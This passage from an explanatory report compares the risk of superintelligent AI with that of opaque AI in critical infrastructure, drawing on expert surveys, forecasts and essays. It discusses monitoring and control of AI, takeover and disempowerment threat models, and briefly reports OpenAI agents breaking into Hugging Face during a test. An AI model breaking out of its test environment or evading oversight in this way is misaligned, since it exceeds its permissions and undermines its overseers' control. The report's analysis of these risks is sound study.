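METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the July models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

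The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages but did neither. Its conclusion implies that the reassurance will weaken as models improve unless the safeguards improve too, but it is not a finding that the models were misaligned. Because the assessment depends on the system being too weak to do much harm, it provides little evidence about a superintelligent one.

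### What would make the harm permanent

Even a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would not necessarily end humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt after almost any disruption. Anyone arguing that an AI disaster would cause extinction therefore has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail, and why no group anywhere would survive, adapt and preserve what it needed to continue.

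Besides extinction, AI could cause two other permanent outcomes. Civilisation might collapse beyond any hope of a viable future while some people remained alive, or humanity might permanently lose its influence over the future, possibly while remaining healthy and prosperous. AI could cause either without killing everyone, so each outcome requires different evidence.

Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that humanity loses its influence, not that everyone dies, so multiplying it by the world's population would overstate the expected deaths. It also leaves out a gradual transfer of decisions to AI that nobody resists, because his premises require systems that seek power.

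Permanent loss of human influence seems easier to cause than extinction, because a misaligned system would only have to stop people from retaking control, not find every isolated community. It could also keep improving its position while they tried. Some people doubt that this would be a catastrophe, because a very intelligent system might create a good future of its own. Carlsmith gives this possibility little weight but accepts that sharing power with AI might one day be right. He objects to people losing that choice because of a mistake in training.

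### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that AI would therefore gain enough power to escape control.

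They object to charts that place mice, chimpanzees, humans and future AI along a single line of intelligence. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because intelligence is not one quantity that anyone can measure across species. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and humans owe most of theirs to tools. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate. The right comparison is therefore between AI and people who use AI.

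By that comparison, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have a decisive advantage in only a few real-world tasks. Computers dominate chess because speed matters in it. When a real-world task requires superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool and people supervise the whole system. In many other fields, chance limits how well anyone can do. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

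They also expect adoption to be slow. A new method has to become a reliable product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factories first had to reorganise around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The developer had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that arrives too late to be useful.

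They argue that people can control AI without completely solving alignment. Companies can audit systems, limit what they can access, monitor them and install automatic shut-offs, much as engineers do with other machinery. Companies have an incentive to do this because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and regulators can add pressure where that incentive is not enough.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a robot which stole paperclips because its owner had told it to hurry would be shut down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. If a misaligned system escaped detection, it would still face the defences that protect power grids and banks from human attackers.

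They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, then ruled out the impact with further measurements. Carlsmith's 5% could similarly reflect a small chance that the danger is very real and a large chance that there is none. If so, research on the premises would be very valuable.

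### How that case has held up

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best of them scored 65% on average, and that AI's economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its test scores. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the newest models did not meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Utilities also still use AI mostly for advice.

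Their claim that people keep control also has some support. People discovered the summer's break-ins, investigated them and changed how they trained later models. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe.

The evidence gives less support to their expectation that AI would outdo people in few fields. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. AI has not clearly beaten the professionals, so the prediction has not failed, but few people would now expect it to hold for long.

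Persuasion is harder to judge. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a poor test, because people often give money willingly. Whether AI can persuade people to do something that seriously harms them remains untested.

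The comparison between AI and people using AI is also becoming harder to sustain in mathematics. Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, much as a person uses a tool to extend their abilities. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If that becomes common, the person may still choose the problem but contribute little to solving it.

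Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest on what happens inside AI companies. They expected automation to take over AI development gradually, but Anthropic estimates that the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. They also argued that the risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. But the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them with something important. A company that develops AI can adopt its own models immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals and power companies would give little protection against a system that escaped from its developer.

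## How likely experts and forecasters think each threat is

Neither threat has a record of past cases, so most published probabilities come from asking people. EA Crux Project's *Misaligned Catastrophe* lists estimates for an AI catastrophe that range from about 0% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The estimates vary partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different events over different periods.

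### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to compare AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

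Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

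The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. Three of them matter most for comparing infrastructure failure with superintelligence:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Brief, local disruption | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | A city-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million |
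| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Several countries without power | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

Under business as usual, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The term means abilities such as deceiving people, hacking, designing weapons and self-copying. With mitigations, their estimate fell to 12%. Their estimate for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%.

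Neither figure is an estimate for superintelligent AI. Dangerous capabilities can cause harm through criminal use or malfunctions as well as misalignment, and a misaligned system can do damage long before it outperforms the best humans at nearly everything.

### The risks closest to infrastructure failure

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, defines 24 risks. Three are close to opaque AI in infrastructure, though none matches it exactly. Lack of transparency leaves people unable to find and correct a system's errors. Lack of robustness means a system fails when conditions vary, including in critical applications. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, and include cascading failures.

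The exact ratings for transparency, robustness and multi-agent risks appear only in charts, such as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, but their ranges can be inferred from the study's text. With mitigations, all 24 risks were still rated as having at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, and only five stayed above 10%. These three are not among the five, so each lies between 5% and 10%, as does misalignment, at 9%. Under business as usual, their range is wider, probably 5% to 20%, because the largest reductions from mitigation that Saeri and colleagues report were 8 to 10 percentage points.

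The study therefore gives little reason to call either threat more likely over five years. Adding the three infrastructure figures would not help, because they overlap. For example, if several utilities' opaque models reacted badly to each other in an unfamiliar heatwave and caused a blackout, it would fit all three definitions.

The experts also rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is, and put finance and information, which includes telecommunications, among the most vulnerable. Power and water are harder to judge because the study groups utilities with shops and warehouses. The panel may also have known little about power and water. Members needed experience or publications in AI risk, so a grid engineer without either would not have qualified.

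### How a blackout can score the same as extinction

The top level of the study's scale has no upper limit, so a very expensive blackout that killed nobody would count the same as the end of humanity. This is the study's main weakness for comparing the two threats.

A blackout would not have to be very expensive to count as catastrophic, because MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* told experts to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm. The Iberian blackout of 2025 cost a few billion euros and killed perhaps 170 people, which makes it "severe" by cost and by deaths. But it left two countries without power, and the scale's example of catastrophic infrastructure damage is "multiple countries without power". Some experts may have taken that example literally. Others may have given more weight to the preceding words, "continental to global infrastructure collapse", and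 excluded such a blackout.

Suppose the experts all had power cuts across several countries in mind when they gave lack of transparency an 8% chance of catastrophic harm, while their 9% for misalignment included a 1% chance of extinction. The two risks would look nearly equal, and readers couldn't tell from the published figures that only the misalignment estimate included extinction.

Journalists have made the top level sound more severe than it is. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". An expert who expected hacking to cause $100 billion in losses but no deaths would have contributed to the same figure.

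### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be added

Eighteen of the risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. These chances can't be added to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they total at least 180%. If all 18 risks were independent and stood at exactly 10%, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped so fully that every catastrophe also counted under the most likely risk, it would equal the chance of that risk, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much the risks overlap, but they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

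The individual figures may also be too high. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a long survey about its dangers. Letting experts rate only their own fields could make this worse, since people who have spent years on a risk usually think it is important. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is not very reassuring, because a true figure of 2% would be within an order of magnitude of 20%.

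Even an accurate figure might not show how much danger AI adds. When Slattery announced the results of *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) on a forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes instead of only AI. If they would barely change, AI may just have become part of everything that was already risky. For infrastructure, this again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

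### A panel that considered both kinds of event

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to predict rare events, regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel answered questions about ordinary and global AI disasters.

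*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems.

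This is the most direct support for the infrastructure threat in any of these surveys. However, the 62% covers all causes together, and AI can introduce an error without being opaque. Fifty deaths is also a low threshold that a single train crash could reach.

The LEAP answers provide a check on the Delphi study. Both LEAP groups thought that the disaster, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035, and they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. If the one-in-four figure also applies only if the disaster happens, the LEAP experts' overall probability by 2031 is about 16%. That is lower than the 21.5% the Delphi experts gave to catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's event should be much more likely, because it can have any AI-related cause and needs only 50 deaths.

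The difference in severity is smaller than the death tolls suggest, because both groups used a $100 billion threshold and the Delphi scale also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy. The Delphi scenario also assumed no new safeguards. Even so, the comparison strongly suggests that the Delphi figures are too high.

Saeri and colleagues report means, while the LEAP figures are medians, which can also make the two panels look further apart than they are. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that means are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But a median can hide a minority who see great danger, and someone who thinks each of the ten people is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 5.9%.

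For the global disaster, LEAP asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The forecasts depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
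|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are the experts' median answers. In the rapid scenario, they put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause at 15%, so they think AI would account for most of the danger. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

The catastrophe question only partly matches the superintelligence threat. It would count a pandemic that terrorists created with AI's help, but not a takeover that left everyone alive but permanently powerless. The panel also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

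According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute misdescribed what an earlier LEAP question asked. The question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, rather than how likely that progress was. The institute revised its report.

### Why superforecasters give lower figures for extinction

In 2022 the same institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and produce figures both groups could accept, but they failed to agree. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster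 gave 0.38%, about an eighth as high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts and forecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so their records give little reason to favor either group.

Those 38 questions could not show who is right about extinction. Suppose each had concerned an event as rare as the two groups think extinction is. If the true probability of each event were 3%, there would be a 31% chance that none happened. At 0.38%, the chance would be 87%. If none happened, that would favour the superforecasters by less than three to one, and the actual questions were about more ordinary things.

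The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that had people with opposite views work together to find out why experts and forecasters disagree. The eleven participants who were worried about AI gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. This gap is much wider than the one between experts and forecasters in general because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly.

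The participants generally followed each other's arguments and still disagreed, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explained only a small part of it. The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could do enormous harm, but that it would take much longer than the worried group expected.

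A difference in method probably explains part of the remaining gap. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and extinction caused by a new technology has never happened. Experts start from an account of how it could happen, as Carlsmith did when he multiplied the probabilities of his six premises. Both methods can mislead, because past frequencies are a poor guide to something new and a detailed account can make an unlikely event seem likely.

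In the 2026 panel, superforecasters thought an ordinary AI disaster slightly more likely than the experts did, so they are not simply complacent about AI. The two groups largely agree about the kind of harm infrastructure failures cause but disagree about extinction. Someone ranking the threats can therefore treat the infrastructure figure as more reliable, though the agreement may partly reflect the low threshold of 50 deaths.

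### What AI researchers and company insiders think

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed nearly 2,800 AI researchers about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate for the next 100 years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. Other respondents were asked only about such catastrophes resulting from people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though one kind of catastrophe cannot be more likely than catastrophe of any kind. The wording of the question evidently affected the answers.

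Estimates by people inside AI companies made headlines in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had more than 110 million views. In response, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

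Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low and was worried instead about superintelligence, which might arise when AI builds a smarter version of itself. METR also judged the risk from the July models to be low.

Hubinger has seen evidence that outsiders have not, and he has little obvious reason to frighten his employer's customers. But people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose his job. His figure is also one person's judgment, not backed by a published calculation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out such odds.

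The table puts the main figures side by side. All are medians except the Delphi means and Hubinger's own estimate.

| Respondents | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | By 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with mitigations |
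| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from lack of transparency, lack of robustness or multi-agent risks | By 2030 | 5–10% each with mitigations |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | By 2050 | 70% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | By 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
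| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |

The figures from 2022 and 2023 are probably out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that in only nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

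### Putting two figures on one horizon

Suppose an analyst wants to turn the LEAP experts' 62% by 2050 into a five-year figure. If the yearly risk r stays constant for n years and the total probability is P, then

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

June 2026 to the end of 2050 is about 24.5 years, so r is 1 − 0.38^(1/24.5), or 3.9% a year. Over five years that gives 1 − 0.961⁵, or about 18%, which is close to the 16% or so by 2031 that the experts' own answers imply. The same rate gives 31% by the end of 2035, which matches the experts' figure.

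The method suits AI-driven accidents because one could happen in any year, in any of thousands of organisations. A constant rate is only an approximation, since utilities will probably give AI more control over time.

If the formula is applied to Hubinger's estimate, a 10% risk in every decade until 2100 adds up to about 54%. Hubinger did not make that claim. The calculation assumes that the danger returns every year at the same strength, but most of the danger from superintelligence depends on whether somebody builds it and what happens soon afterwards.

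It makes more sense to separate those two questions:

P(catastrophe by a given year) = P(superintelligence by then) × P(catastrophe | superintelligence)

A forecaster might see a 25% chance that superintelligence would end in catastrophe, a 40% chance that it arrives within ten years and an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100. If any catastrophe follows soon after arrival, the risk is 10% for the decade and 20% for the century. That forecaster would agree with Hubinger about the next ten years but put the risk by 2100 far below 54%.

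No formula can convert a figure for one event into a figure for another. The Delphi study's 21.5% can't be turned into a chance of extinction, because the experts were never asked how much of it they meant for extinction. The LEAP experts' 5% by 2050 applies only if progress is rapid, so an analyst has to decide how likely that is before using it. If the slow and rapid scenarios were equally likely, with nothing in between, the figure would be 3%.

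The safest comparison uses one group's forecasts of two clearly defined events by the same date, and LEAP comes closest to providing it. Its experts gave a 62% chance of an ordinary AI disaster by 2050, and a 1% to 5% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. If a third of the ordinary disasters were infrastructure failures, which is only an assumption, the probability of an infrastructure disaster would be about 20%, or 4 to 20 times that of the global catastrophe. This ratio does not account for the difference in deaths, which might be 50 in an infrastructure disaster and more than 800 million in the global catastrophe.

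## How each threat changes the other

The two threats may not be separate events, although comparing their probabilities treats them that way. Repeated infrastructure failures could leave a society too weak to survive a later shock, or too busy to control a dangerous AI system. Meanwhile, more capable AI is already finding flaws in software shared by organisations all over the world.

### Two pathways to an existential catastrophe

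Kasirzadeh describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive pathway, a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, is enough. On the accumulative pathway, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

She traces both pathways through four stages, which she takes from the study of complex systems:

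1. Perturbation: something goes wrong, such as a faulty update to a model that forecasts electricity demand.
2. Propagation: the error reaches other systems that rely on the forecast.
3. Amplification: those systems react in ways that make the original problem worse, as the trading programs did in the flash crash.
4. Transition: the damage passes a threshold, and the whole system changes to a state from which it does not return by itself.

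On the decisive pathway, the harm comes entirely from one superintelligent system that can reach almost everything else. Each gain in computing power helps it gain more and makes it harder to stop. On the accumulative pathway, the harm starts in many ordinary AI systems. Each affects only part of society, but their effects reinforce each other where they overlap.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fakes are so convincing that people no longer trust real documents. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

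This story has no superintelligent AI. Faulty AI in hospitals and communication networks makes the crisis worse, but the final blow is a deliberate attack, and most of the earlier damage is to jobs, trust and political rights. Opacity would matter mainly because it would slow repairs.

Slow repairs allow damage to accumulate. The average number of unrepaired disruptions equals the number that occur each year multiplied by the years each takes to repair. A country with two serious disruptions a year has an average of 0.5 unrepaired if each takes three months to repair, and 4 if each takes two years. When many disruptions need the same engineers and money, repairs may slow further and the backlog may keep growing. By slowing repairs, opaque AI could therefore push a society along the accumulative pathway even if it caused no extra failures.

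### Whether society would recover

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived every time. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. These connections explain why a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Connected countries can also help each other recover, as when France and Morocco supplied electricity to restart the Spanish grid.

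Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that people who saw their jobs and rights disappearing would organise against the process and might slow or reverse it. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries and she calls for research on when correcting forces fail. But nobody in her thought experiment resists successfully, and she does not estimate how likely the scenario is. She sees "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative pathway less plausible than the decisive one, but this does not show that the two are equally likely.

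Jedlička does not think resistance would make the future safe. People who expect powerful AI might do serious damage whether or not it arrives, much as bank customers who fear their bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to three philosophers who had listed ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. Vredenburgh points out that this would not block the accumulative pathway, because ordinary AI could still weaken institutions.

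The three philosophers also thought that a serious accident might frighten governments into a ban. Vredenburgh doubts that the accumulative pathway would provide a warning in time. For decades before the financial crisis, banks held smaller and smaller cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the weakness did not cause failures that would have led to stricter rules. Similarly, a utility whose staff have lost their manual skills might get through every small emergency with help from neighbouring utilities, until a large one leaves none of them able to help. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate whether banks would survive a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants ways to measure how vulnerable other social systems are to AI.

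She also explains why a rule against taking serious risks might not help. Suppose that 500 decisions to deploy AI each carry an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers them one at a time could reasonably approve them all, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 4.9%.

### Present AI as a risk factor

AI could also make other existential catastrophes more likely without causing one itself. An existential risk factor is a situation that makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but it could lead to the use of far worse weapons.

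*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes several routes of this kind from AI that already exists. Systems that recommend false information make it harder for people to agree on how to handle a pandemic or climate change. Military rivalry over AI makes nuclear war more likely. One route leads directly to the superintelligence threat. Countries or companies racing each other may cut corners on safety, and may still be doing so when one of them builds a system as capable as people.

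Large infrastructure failures would fit the definition too. A government trying to restore power to 50 million people has less time to supervise AI companies, and it may hand more control to AI if that seems the fastest way to get services running.

Even a small effect of this kind could outweigh the direct harm. Suppose the chance of human extinction this century is 10%, and repeated blackouts raise it to 10.5%. For 8 billion people, that increase amounts to 40 million expected deaths, compared with 270,000 at the top of the range for an extreme blackout. But nobody has measured the effect, and the half-point increase is invented. AI might even lower the total risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to help with many of the same dangers, but they largely leave out its benefits, so their work does not show the net effect.

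### Losing influence without a collapse

Humanity could also lose control while everything appears to be going well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

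If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will have strong reasons to replace people, and those that refuse may lose out to competitors. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Attempts to fix one part of the problem could worsen another. For example, if the state paid everyone an income out of AI profits, people would keep their spending power but would depend on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

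Opacity would help this process along. A minister can question an official about a decision, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for any person to review. People could lose the ability to change course while power cuts became rare and the economy grew, so a regulator who measured only outages would see things improving.

None of this requires a system that seeks power or disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if each AI system did exactly what its designers asked, the combined result could drift away from what people want. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would fall to people outside AI companies who manage AI's place in society and make sure that people's needs are met.

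Jedlička's objection also applies here, since people who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so much depends on whether people act while they still have leverage. Gradual disempowerment fits neither threat, because it does not require superintelligence and inspectable models alone would not prevent it. Ranking the two threats therefore leaves it out.

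### Whether superintelligence would add much danger

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that superintelligence deserves little priority because humanity may already be in so much danger. He separates an intelligence from the equipment it controls. A superintelligent system with no connection to the outside world could do nothing, and a connected one would at first have to use weapons and networks that people can already misuse. If people are likely to destroy civilisation with these anyway, superintelligence would add little to the danger.

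Let h be the probability of catastrophe from other causes and s the probability that superintelligence would cause one. If the two are independent, superintelligence adds

(1 − h) × s

because it makes a difference only if the other causes have not already brought catastrophe. The table sets s at 0.9, which is deliberately high.

| Risk from other causes (h) | Added by superintelligence | Total risk |
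|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.905 |

Sotos's example resembles the top row. If other causes have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even a murderous superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to that risk. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on a very high h. At an h of 0.05, the ceiling reduces the danger from superintelligence by only a twentieth.

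The forecasts suggest that h is low. If AI progresses rapidly, the LEAP experts expect a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance of one related to AI, which leaves roughly 5% for everything else. Some of the AI-related 10% would involve people misusing ordinary AI, which Sotos would count under h. Even if the full 10% counted, h would be only 0.15, and superintelligence could still add 0.765. Opaque infrastructure AI can't raise h much by itself, because even a months-long blackout is very unlikely to be permanent.

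Sotos also makes the argument in terms of how long civilisation would last. If 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending it, it would have an even chance of surviving 231 years. A superintelligence only as dangerous as one more such person would shorten that by 28 days. But Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance per year, which he treats as equivalent to 50,000 extra people. Adding them to the 3,000 cuts the 231 years to about 13. He replies that the world is more likely to have 50,000 people with this ability than software with the goal of killing everyone, and likely to have them sooner. So the argument still depends on how dangerous people already are.

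Each danger also puts a ceiling on the benefit of removing the other. If h and s are both 0.9, removing either one lowers the total risk only from 0.99 to 0.9, so each could seem unimportant because of the other. Halving one would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 5.5%, while halving both would raise it to about 30%. When both dangers are very large, work on one is worth more if somebody is also working on the other.

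Sotos is more convincing about what to do. He observes that systems which supply food, water and energy are connected to the internet without the kind of protection the United States gives its nuclear weapons. Protecting them would help against any person or AI that tried to misuse them. He also rejects the idea that defence against a superintelligence is hopeless. Even a clever plan might need equipment that takes months to build, which would give people time to stop it. But he counts words as a way of acting on the world, and a system that can talk to people might persuade them to remove the protections.

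### How more capable AI exposes infrastructure

In October 2026, security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes were available, and that Amazon recorded one four days earlier. OpenAI's claim could still be true, since attackers could have learned of the flaws after the researchers did.

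Repairing a flaw does not protect an organisation that fails to install the repair. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. One of the October repairs was also incomplete. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the developers corrected it in November, along with six other critical flaws.

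PHP mostly runs websites, so an attacker who used this flaw to get into a utility would still have to reach the equipment that controls its pumps and breakers. The case matters more as an example of common-mode failure, because one flaw exposed a large share of the world's organisations at once.

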